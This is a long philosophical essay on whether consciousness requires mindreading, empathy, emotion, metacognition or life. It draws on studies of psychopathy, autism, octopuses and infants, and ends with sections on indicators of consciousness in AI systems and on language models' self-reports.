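Humphrey (1982), in *Consciousness: a just-so story*, suggests that consciousness helped our ancestors understand other people by letting them draw on their own experience. If you see a man looking in the larder, and you know that hunger sends you there, you can assume that he is hungry too. Without any access to your own mind, you would have to learn from observation that people tend to do this when they haven't eaten for five hours. Humphrey thinks the shortcut became valuable when our ancestors began to live in groups whose members depended on each other and also schemed against each other. Before that, he supposes, they had "clever brains, but blank minds" and behaved as if hungry or frightened without feeling anything. He doubts that any other species has become conscious in the same way.

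Humphrey's story explains why introspection would be useful, but not why there would have been no experience before it. He assumes there was none because he equates consciousness with self-consciousness and says he knows of no other kind. If apes feel hunger without reflecting on it, social life may have produced introspection long after experience began. Humphrey later said he had not changed his mind about our special talent for mindreading, though he wanted to "pull back a bit". In his 2022 book *Sentience*, he extends consciousness to mammals and birds.

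In *The evolution of consciousness*, Carruthers doubts that introspection could have come before mindreading. Suppose you are stalking a deer and notice a rival hunter. To find out whether he can see the deer, you might imagine the view from where he stands. But you wouldn't do this unless you wanted to know what he sees, and you can't want to know that without already having the concept of seeing. This is a good objection, though the two abilities could have developed together in small steps.

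Chris Frith, who proposed the explanation of movements that feel alien, gives consciousness a different social purpose. Frith, in *Metacognition and the Social Mind*, argues that the key to its evolution is the ability to examine one's own experience and tell someone else about it. In an experiment that he published with Bahador Bahrami and others in 2010, two people watched a pair of brief displays, and each said which display contained a patch of higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. The results fitted a simple formula:

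s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how well each person detects the patch alone. If both score 1, the pair scores 1.41. If one scores 1 and the other 0.3, the pair scores 0.92, so the better observer should ignore her partner.

People with similar eyesight gain by telling each other what they saw and how sure they were. This is some evidence about what reports are for, but people can still see when they have nobody to report to. *What's the Use of Consciousness?* (Frith and Metzinger, 2016) assumes that experience improves some human behaviour, and gives regret a special role. But anyone who feels regret already has feelings, so regret could explain only a later and richer kind of consciousness.

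### One model of attention for oneself and others

In the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, attention is a competition between signals for the brain's limited resources. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain controls this competition better with a simplified model of it, just as it uses a simplified model of the body to control movement. The model leaves out the neurons and the competition, and its content leads the brain to conclude that it has a subjective experience. Critics may accept this as an explanation of why we *believe* we have experiences and still ask why we have them.

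The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* reports Graziano and Sabine Kastner's view that the same machinery works out what other people are aware of and what we are aware of ourselves. That would explain why the two abilities go together in humans. But a creature that never met another would still have to control its own attention, so the theory doesn't make mindreading a requirement for consciousness.

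Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021), in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, scanned people as they read stories in which they or someone else paid attention to an object. In some stories the person chose to attend to the object, and in others it caught their attention. Activity where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet differed between the two kinds of attention, and between stories about oneself and stories about someone else. This fits Graziano's theory, but understanding a story about attention is different from being aware of something.

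A more direct test compared brain activity when people were and were not aware of what they saw. The networks associated with awareness overlapped the same region, the temporoparietal junction, on both sides of the brain. Morales and others objected that attention had also differed between the two conditions. Graziano (2018), in *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, agrees that attention behaves differently without awareness, but thinks this probably doesn't explain the result. Even if he is right, the overlap doesn't show that someone who lost the ability to understand other minds would lose experience too.

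### Experience and the concept of seeming

Carruthers's earlier theory requires mindreading for consciousness. It holds that a perception is conscious if you are disposed to think about having it, and *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)* specifies that the system that does this thinking must understand the difference between how things are and how they seem. A desert traveller uses this distinction when she thinks that the oasis ahead may only seem to be there.

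In his account, animals first evolved perceptions that they could use in thinking. Our ancestors then evolved a mindreading faculty, which needed access to those perceptions to interpret speech and gestures. That access was enough to make the perceptions conscious. Experience was therefore a by-product of understanding other people, and no animal without that understanding could have it. In *Animal consciousness might not matter*, Carruthers accepts that few animals besides humans would be conscious if a theory of this kind were true.

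Someone could agree that the rest of the mind helps determine what a perception represents and still doubt that experience requires mindreading. A two-year-old with earache may be unable to think that her ear only seems to hurt, but it's hard to see why she would need that thought, or even the capacity for it, to feel the pain.

### Psychopathy and frontotemporal dementia

People who have lost some empathy or mindreading can help test these claims. In 1997 James Blair and others showed 18 men with psychopathy and 18 other men pictures of people in distress, along with threatening and neutral pictures. The men with psychopathy sweated less than the others at the pictures of distress, but about as much at the threatening ones. Men with psychopathy may share less of other people's feelings while understanding those feelings well enough to exploit them.

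In a 2010 study by Alice Jones and others, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about how their victims felt, whereas autistic boys had more trouble working out what other people were thinking.

Psychopathy is not a complete loss of empathy. Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and others scanned offenders with psychopathy as they watched videos of hands being stroked or hurt, and found that their brains responded less than other people's. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, so perhaps people with psychopathy can empathise but usually don't.

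The psychologist Robert Hare describes a rapist who said he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been frightened himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. If he was telling the truth, his fear was unusual, but he had other experiences. People with psychopathy are also easily bored, and proneness to boredom is on Hare's checklist for the condition.

Frontotemporal dementia can damage both empathy and the understanding of other minds. In its behavioural form, a loss of sympathy or empathy is one of six main signs. For example, a man who was always affectionate might see his wife break her arm and ask when lunch will be ready. In 2002 Carol Gregory and others found that such patients also do badly on tests of mindreading, including one where they must notice that a character in a story has said something tactless.

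Many patients say they are as caring as ever, but their families disagree. A patient who misjudges his own kindness can still report accurately that his soup is too hot. Patients in the earlier stages talk about what they see and want, and many develop a craving for sweet food. Normal empathy and mindreading are therefore not necessary for staying conscious. Because the disease usually starts in middle age or later, these cases can't show whether people need either capacity to become conscious.

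### Autism and self-awareness

Autism is present from early childhood, so it bears more directly on how people become conscious. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness*, Uta Frith and Francesca Happé (1999) proposed that some autistic people have as much trouble knowing their own minds as knowing other people's. They relied partly on a test in which children watch Sally put a marble in her box and leave, and then watch Anne move it to her own basket. Most four-year-olds know that Sally will look in the box, but many autistic children still fail the test at a much later age. Frith and Happé argue that if the same mechanism identifies thoughts in oneself and in others, these children may not recognise their own thoughts as thoughts either.

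In one study, 23 autistic children with an average age of 13 had to say who knew what was in a box after either they or the experimenter had looked inside. Only 13 of the children answered correctly, and every child who was right about their own knowledge was also right about the experimenter's. But the children's average verbal ability was that of a six-year-old, and some may have had trouble with the word "know".

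Williams (2010) writes in *Theory of own mind in autism* that the dominant view is arguably that we use the same mechanism to understand our own minds and other people's. Nichols and Stich reject this view in *Reading One's Own Mind*. They argue that a simple mechanism could take any belief you have, such as that it is raining, and produce the belief that you believe it, without any understanding of other people.

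Frith and Happé also describe three men with Asperger syndrome who carried a beeper and noted what was in their minds whenever it sounded. Robert, who did best on tests of mindreading, quickly understood the task and reported, for example, picturing a suspicious car he had just seen from a train. Nelson needed four sessions to get used to it. Peter, who did worst on the tests, never did, and wrote down only what he was doing, such as unscrewing a bottle of disinfectant. The match between mindreading and introspection could be a coincidence, since there were only three men.

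Peter could describe some of his experiences, though. When an interviewer interrupted to ask what was in his mind, he reported a picture of a chart he had drawn of the moon's phases, with the eclipses missing. Frith and Happé say that autistic people do not lack mental states. Carruthers, in *Autism as Mind-Blindness*, also thinks that they must have thoughts and emotional feelings, even if they have trouble identifying them. Raffman's reply to Frith and Happé, *What autism may tell us about self-awareness*, is also about self-awareness, and lacking self-awareness is not the same as lacking experience.

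Temple Grandin, an autistic writer, recalls spending hours at the beach as a child, letting sand run through her fingers and studying how it flowed. Frith and Happé think that writers like her probably had no intuitive understanding of minds at that age. If they are right and her memory is accurate, she had vivid experiences before she could easily think about anyone's mind, including her own. She might have reinterpreted the memory later, but it seems unlikely that she experienced nothing at the time.

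Some unusual reports concern only one kind of experience, such as pain. Frith and Happé mention an autistic girl with acute appendicitis who had not complained of pain and did not say anything was wrong when asked how she felt. They suggest that such people may feel pain without the misery that comes from reflecting on it. Alternatively, she may have been in agony and unable to say so.

Later research has made it less plausible that autistic people generally lack empathy. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and others scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received a painful shock. Whether or not they were autistic, people with more alexithymia (difficulty identifying their own emotions) had a weaker response in the insula. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued in 2019 that the evidence for a general failure of mindreading is also weak, partly because the tests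 depend heavily on language and different tests often give conflicting results. If autistic people have more empathy or mindreading ability than was assumed, their experiences are weaker evidence about what a mind without that capacity is like.

### Infants and solitary animals

Infants can't pass the test about Sally's marble, but they may have a simpler form of mindreading. *Mechanisms of social cognition* (Frith and Frith, 2012) reports that infants under a year old and some other species automatically track intentions, desires or beliefs. Some of the infant experiments have been hard to replicate. If the results hold, infants are a counterexample only to the claim that experience requires *explicit* thoughts about minds, or an understanding of the difference between how things are and how they seem. On the account of development that Carruthers discusses, children lack that understanding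 until about age three.

Octopuses are a better test, because most species spend much of their lives alone. The mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young grow up without her. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid. Afterwards they tended the injection site with their beaks and avoided the chamber where they had been injected, although they had liked it before. They also came to prefer a chamber where she had given them a local anaesthetic. We would not expect animals that merely reacted by reflex to do this.

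If these octopuses felt pain, experience does not require a rich social life. But the evidence for their pain is behavioural, and someone who thinks experience requires mindreading could say they learned to avoid the chamber without feeling anything. Octopuses may also have some form of mindreading, since an animal that stalks crabs and hides from predators might benefit from tracking what other animals can see. Some octopuses hunt alongside fish and punch the ones that don't contribute.

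Carruthers now thinks that some questions about animal experience have no answer. In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he says that we get the concept of phenomenal consciousness from our own case, by thinking about *this*. On his account, asking whether another being has it means asking whether that being's mind would prompt the same judgement if it had our dispositions to make such judgements. The answer is yes for an adult human, but he thinks nothing settles it for many animals. Octopuses therefore can't serve as a test, and he can't cite them as examples of animals without experience.

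### Recognising experience in others

People may also associate empathy with consciousness because they use it to recognise consciousness in others. Daniel Dennett pointed out that we often predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, as when we say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen. He called this the intentional stance. Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack added a phenomenal stance, which Theriault and Young (2014) describe in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* as attributing emotional experience to others. The phenomenal stance brings moral concern with it, whereas you can predict a chess computer's next move without any concern for the computer. Friedman and Jack associate the phenomenal stance with emotionally engaged thinking about others, and with a pattern of brain activity in which one large network becomes more active and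 another less.

If this is right, someone with little empathy could be good at predicting people but slow to regard them as having feelings. It wouldn't follow that he had no experience of his own. Observers can also overlook experience in a killer who seems like a machine because he shows no feeling for his victims, though he may still feel pain and look forward to a meal.

People distinguish experience from intelligence when they think about minds. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dead woman, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions, the capacity to feel and the capacity to plan and act. People thought the baby could feel a great deal but do little, and they thought the reverse of God.

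Sympathy and self-interest both affect these judgements, even without new evidence about what the other can feel. In 2013 Adrian Ward and others found that people attributed more mind to robots and patients in a vegetative state after reading that someone had deliberately harmed them. In 2012 Brock Bastian and others found that people attributed less mind to cows and sheep if they were about to eat beef or lamb.

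Expressions of emotion also make AI systems seem more conscious. In 2025 Bongsu Kang and others asked 123 people to read passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a language model, and judge how conscious it seemed. It seemed more conscious when it wrote about its own emotions or reflected on its own thinking, and less so when the passage emphasised knowledge. In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67 per cent thought ChatGPT might have some degree of experience, and people who used it more gave it higher ratings. Regular users may have noticed something that others missed, or people who already thought of it as conscious may have used it more.

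Neither study measured whether the systems have experiences. A language model can learn to write about sadness from people who were sad, so its emotional language is weak evidence that it feels anything. We judge consciousness partly by familiar signs of emotion, so a warm reply can make a chatbot seem conscious, and an octopus may seem less conscious than it is because it has no face that we can read.

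## How narrowly a capacity should be described

Whether every conscious being needs a capacity depends partly on how much human detail goes into describing it. A theorist who defines emotion by its human form can underrate octopuses. For example, an octopus probably never feels fear if the word means what a person feels on meeting a bear. A broader definition, on which fear is any state that makes a thing avoid harm, would include the octopus, but also a robot that backs away from stairs.

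### Block's dilemma

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) raises this difficulty for functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever has certain causes and effects. In a toy version of the view, pain is the state that is caused by skin damage and causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. Block points out that one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected in this way. The machine would presumably feel no pain.

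Block calls a theory "liberal" if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and "chauvinist" if it denies them to things that have them. We could exclude the machine by describing pain in more detail, for example by mentioning nerve signals or movements of the arms and legs. But that description could also wrongly exclude snakes, which have no arms or legs, and imaginable creatures that communicate with magnetic fields. If we allow any inputs and outputs, the description fits far too many things. Block imagines a rich man who takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its credits and debits to relate to each other as his own mental states do. Block is certain that the economy would have no mind. He doubts that any description avoids both errors, though he offers this as a challenge to functionalists, not a proof.

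Liberalism is mainly a problem for someone who says that a capacity is enough for experience. Someone who says only that experience *requires* the capacity can describe it loosely without implying that Bolivia is conscious, because Bolivia might fail some other requirement. But a very loose requirement, such as "every conscious being responds to something", is hardly worth stating, because even if it is true, it rules out almost nothing. A narrow one, such as "every conscious being is afraid of snakes", rules out a great deal but is false, because S.M. is conscious and does not fear them.

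Block considers one possible solution, a "universal psychology" that covers every creature with a mind. Scientists would start with the creatures that seem to have minds and look for concepts that fit most of them, much as geneticists and linguists began with a rough idea of their subject. The result would depend somewhat on which creatures they found first, and Block expects that it would remain indeterminate whether many possible organisms have minds.

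### The specificity problem

Theories of consciousness face the same choice, which Shevlin calls the specificity problem in *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status*. Global workspace theory, for example, can be interpreted as saying that a system is conscious if it shares information throughout itself, which might include quite simple systems. It can also be interpreted as requiring that the information enter working memory or be available for report, and far fewer systems would meet that requirement. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's leading defenders, has described consciousness as just brain-wide information sharing, but has also called the capacity to report a key feature of conscious states.

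Experiments on healthy adults don't easily separate the strict and loose versions, because adults who share information across the brain can also hold it in working memory and report it. The strict version therefore has the best evidence but is little help in understanding a crab. The loose version might apply to a crab, but there is much less evidence that wide sharing is enough by itself.

The loose version can lead to surprising conclusions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that if workspace theory is correct, language agents might easily be made conscious, unless they already are. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with other components, such as a memory and a planner. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* suggests that many animals may share a core broadcasting mechanism. But adapting the theory to other animals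 may take more than removing the details specific to humans. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* finds that the human model matches the architecture behind unlimited associative learning, but that both need important changes to fit the earliest vertebrates.

A theorist can also divide her confidence between the versions. Suppose she is sure that some form of workspace theory is true, and gives a 20 per cent chance that wide sharing is enough, 50 per cent that working memory is also needed, and 30 per cent that the ability to report is needed too. A crab that only shares information widely then has a 20 per cent chance of being conscious, and a dog that also has working memory but cannot report has a 70 per cent chance. This is more honest than picking one version. But the percentages are her own judgements, and experiments on adults who meet all three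 conditions do little to help her choose them.

There may be no right version. Birch argues that, on one form of materialism, "phenomenal consciousness" could refer to any of several properties that always occur together in fully conscious humans but not in other animals. Nothing would then settle which property the phrase refers to, or whether some animals are conscious. Carruthers holds a similar view, but Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, objects that Carruthers's argument would equally imply that there are no facts about human consciousness. That would be a good reason to reject the argument, because there is clearly something it is like to have toothache.

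### From fear to a reward signal

Emotion can be described at several levels, starting with human fear. LeDoux and Brown use "fear" only for a person's awareness that she herself is in danger. Adults and older children can have fear in this sense, and perhaps apes can too. The best reason to describe emotion this narrowly is that people can report what they feel. But this description excludes newborns, so it is much too narrow to be a requirement for all experience.

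The next level is a basic emotion, such as activity in Panksepp's FEAR system. All mammals qualify, and birds probably do too. Electrical stimulation of similar brain sites produces similar behaviour in different mammals, and animals will work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and other kinds off, which suggests that the stimulation feels good or bad to them. But an octopus's nervous system evolved separately from ours, and most of its neurons are in its arms. If an emotion has to involve the mammalian circuits, octopuses have no emotions, even if an injection of acid hurts them.

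Bare valence, the feeling that something is good or bad, is a less demanding capacity than basic emotion. If animals that weigh harms against benefits feel them, then octopuses, crabs and perhaps insects have valence. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs were more likely to leave a shell of a kind they liked less. A fixed reflex would not have depended on the quality of the shell. Valence is the least demanding description that still mentions a feeling, which is a good reason not to choose a more minimal one. But because valence is felt by definition, showing that a crab has it requires showing that the crab has experiences.

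The fourth level is a bodily need signal. Newen and Montemayor discuss Derek Denton's "primordial emotions", such as hunger, thirst and pain, which can take over a person's whole attention. Like Solms, they think such feelings begin when the body leaves its safe range. If we keep the signal and the response but drop the feeling, all living things probably qualify. Plants, for example, close the pores in their leaves when they are short of water. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger may also qualify, if a battery counts as part of a body. One reason to stop at this level is that researchers can check for need signals without first deciding what is conscious. But a need signal is not enough for a feeling, because the body deals with many needs without our feeling them.

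A machine can have much more than a need signal and still not clearly feel anything. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, describes a controller in which unmet needs produce values for urgency and mood. Stored records of similar situations add a kind of hunch, though the controller can't recall the episodes themselves. The controller combines these values with the hunch, selects a general policy such as fleeing, turns it into a particular action and stores the result. Borotschnig deliberately left out any workspace and any representation of the controller's own states, and he doesn't claim that the controller feels anything. His design shows that a system can use something like emotion to guide its actions without the features that workspace and higher-order theorists consider essential for consciousness.

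The loosest description of affect counts any reward signal, a number that a program uses to learn which actions to repeat. Under this description, even a simple program that learns noughts and crosses has affect. Chalmers mentions proposals to equate affect with reward or expected reward, but says there is little consensus about them. The best support for them is that some dopamine cells in the brain respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. But Berridge links dopamine more closely with wanting than with liking.

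It would also be odd if positive rewards were pleasures and negative ones were pains, because a programmer could then abolish a program's pain just by adding a large enough number to every reward. Suppose a program keeps choosing actions for ever, and gives each reward 90 per cent of the weight of the one before it. Adding 10 to every reward raises the expected total for every choice by 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so the program still prefers the same actions. Rewards of −1 and −2 become 9 and 8, but its behaviour doesn't have to change.

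The difference between expected and actual reward is a better candidate. Many programs calculate it as:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, γ is the weight of 0.9, and V is the total reward the program expects from a situation. Once the program has learned the new totals, adding 10 to every reward changes δ by 10 + 90 − 100 = 0. So the sign of δ doesn't depend on where the programmer put zero. But δ is still only the result of simple arithmetic, and hardly anyone thinks that a program that learns noughts and crosses is disappointed when δ is negative.

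In the claim that all experience requires emotion, emotion seems best described as valence. The narrower descriptions exclude beings that very probably have experiences, and the looser ones no longer describe a feeling.

### The other three capacities

| Capacity | Description | What qualifies | Reason to stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Thinking "I'm not sure I saw that" | People from about age four | They can tell us about it |
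| | Confidence that guides searching or betting | Infants and monkeys | It needs no language |
| | Any estimate of one's own error | A phone that draws a wider circle on the map when it is less sure where it is | It is easy to check |
| Volition | Pursuing an aim because one judges it worthwhile | Adults and older children | It fits what we hold people responsible for |
| | Weighing goals and learning from results | Many animals and some robots | It excludes simple reflexes |
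| | Correcting a departure from a set value | Thermostats | It assumes nothing about minds |
| Empathy | Compassion for someone whose situation one understands | People and perhaps apes | It fits the everyday word |
| | Becoming distressed when another is distressed | Babies and many other mammals | It needs no thoughts about minds |
| | Changing in response to another's signal | Plants that react to chemicals from damaged neighbours | It covers every kind of communication |

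An ordinary phone meets the loosest descriptions of all three. It estimates the error in its location, slows down when it gets too hot, and responds to signals from other phones. It also saves power when its battery is low, which is a little like having a need. If meeting these descriptions were enough for consciousness, the phone would be conscious.

Some disputes about what consciousness requires, such as the one between Rosenthal and Lau over metacognition, are partly disputes about these levels.

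### Profiles instead of a single scale

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton propose describing an animal's consciousness along five dimensions instead of using the human mind as a single standard. Perceptual richness is how much detail the animal experiences through a given sense, and evaluative richness is how varied and finely graded its good and bad feelings are. The other three dimensions are how unified its experience is at one time, how well its experience connects across time, and how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world.

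An animal could rank high on one dimension of consciousness and low on another, which a single scale from worms to humans can't show. An octopus, for instance, might see in great detail but have less unified experience than we do, because its arms can do so much without its central brain.

Evaluative richness corresponds to affect, and self-awareness bears on some kinds of metacognition. Volition and empathy have no dimension of their own. An animal with rich perception and no evaluative richness would be like a philosophical Vulcan, but drawing such a profile doesn't show that the animal could exist. The profiles also don't show whether an animal has experience, because they only describe what its experience is like if it has any.

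To judge whether an animal is conscious, Birch looks for a cluster of abilities that seem to depend on conscious perception in humans. One is trace conditioning, such as learning that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye when there is a gap between the two. Researchers still dispute whether this requires awareness. If an animal had many of these abilities, and lost them when researchers presented a stimulus in a way that humans would not consciously perceive, that would be good evidence of consciousness. Shevlin points out that a higher-order theorist could resist this conclusion, because in humans a signal strong enough for such learning may also trigger a higher-order thought, and that thought may be what makes the signal conscious. He also thinks the method works less well for machines, which may produce the same behaviour in very different ways.

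### Indicators for AI systems

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories and looked for them in how AI systems work. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building one that met the indicators.

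The list includes metacognition as monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise, much as in Lau's theory. One indicator of volition is learning from feedback and pursuing goals, especially when this involves responding flexibly to competing goals. Another is a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, with a strong tendency to revise beliefs in line with metacognitive monitoring. The list has no separate indicator for emotion or empathy. This reflects the theories that Butlin and colleagues drew on, and isn't evidence that experience can occur without them.

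Whether the list of indicators leaves out emotion depends on how loosely we describe emotion. The list includes learning from feedback, which usually involves something like a reward signal, so on the loosest description it already includes emotion. But if emotion has to involve good or bad feelings, a system might meet every indicator without having emotions.

In 2025 Butlin, Long and others, now including Chalmers and Bayne, presented the approach as a general method. Researchers derive indicators from existing or future theories and use them to raise or lower their confidence that a system is conscious. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions whether conscious AI is practically possible and whether we can judge that a particular system is conscious. Researchers also still have to decide how closely a program's "workspace" must resemble a human one, which is an instance of the specificity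 problem.

Chalmers thinks AI systems might have sensory or cognitive experience before they have affect. In 2023 he listed things AI systems then seemed to lack, including senses and a body, models of the world and of themselves, a global workspace and unified agency. He thinks a system with all of these might well see and perhaps think consciously, but it is much less clear that it would feel pleasure or pain. If affect came later, that would reverse the order in which consciousness seems to have evolved in animals. This order is possible only if experience doesn't require affect, so Solms would say that a system without affect had no experiences at all.

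### Asking a language model

Shevlin explains why asking an AI system whether it is conscious, though the simplest test, tells us little. A model may generate claims to have experiences only because people make such claims in the text it was trained on. Companies have probably also trained many models not to generate these claims, so a denial isn't informative either.

Edwin Turner and Susan Schneider suggested removing all discussion of consciousness from an AI system's training data and seeing whether the system still raised the subject. But Shevlin, drawing on David Udell and Schwitzgebel, notes that ordinary language is full of psychological terms, many of them hard to spot. A system might learn to talk about experience from whatever was left. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body would not accept the result even if all such terms were removed.

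In 2025 Cameron Berg and two colleagues tried to bypass the training by changing a model's internal activity. They prompted Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to focus on its own processing, and weakened or strengthened patterns of activity associated with deception and role-play. The model produced claims of having experiences in 96 per cent of trials when the patterns were weakened, and in 16 per cent when they were strengthened.

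Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes a result of this kind as a lie-detector test, in which models that claim to be conscious "think they're telling the truth". It adds that the models may still only be copying human text. This is a serious possibility because researchers label patterns inside a model partly by the text that activates them, so weakening the "deception" patterns may only make the model write more like a sincere person, and sincere people say they are conscious. Prompting the model to focus on itself may also have encouraged such claims. The experiment suggests that a model's denials depend partly on patterns associated with pretence, but it doesn't show that the model's claims to have experiences are true.

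### Function or life

When we remove human details from a description of consciousness, we have to decide what to keep. Functionalists keep the way a system is organised. On the computational version of this view, the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* points out that this view doesn't guarantee that today's computers could be conscious, because they can't perform every kind of computation. But many functionalists think consciousness depends on broad features of the brain, such as selecting some information for wider use, and these seem possible on ordinary computers.

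Biological naturalists think the description of a capacity such as emotion should include being alive. Seth defends this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that a brain has no clear division between software and hardware. A neuron has to keep itself alive while it processes signals, and its firing may help it deal with its waste products. Seth thinks emotions are rooted in the brain's efforts to predict and control the state of the body, and that this regulation extends to the metabolism of single cells. A computer can simulate a storm without getting wet, and he thinks it could simulate a brain without having experiences.

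Functionalists often reply with a thought experiment that Chalmers developed in the 1990s, in which surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. You would still say that you see red. If your experience faded during the replacement, you would be badly wrong about your own mind although nothing in your reasoning had changed, which seems implausible. Seth can answer that no chip could do everything a neuron does unless it had a metabolism too. A functionalist will say that the chip needs to copy only the functions that matter for consciousness, but the two sides disagree about which functions those are.

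All the beings we are confident are conscious are alive, but they also all evolved on Earth and are made largely of carbon compounds, and few people think consciousness requires coming from Earth. Seth therefore needs a further reason to think it requires life. His best one is the link between feeling and keeping a body alive, which is plausible for hunger and pain but less so for seeing a grey wall.

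"Life" can also be described more or less narrowly. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". A machine that repaired itself and would fall apart without those repairs might qualify, or it might need a metabolism in every part, as an animal has in every cell. Yeast has a metabolism, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious, so a biological naturalist still has to say what else consciousness requires.
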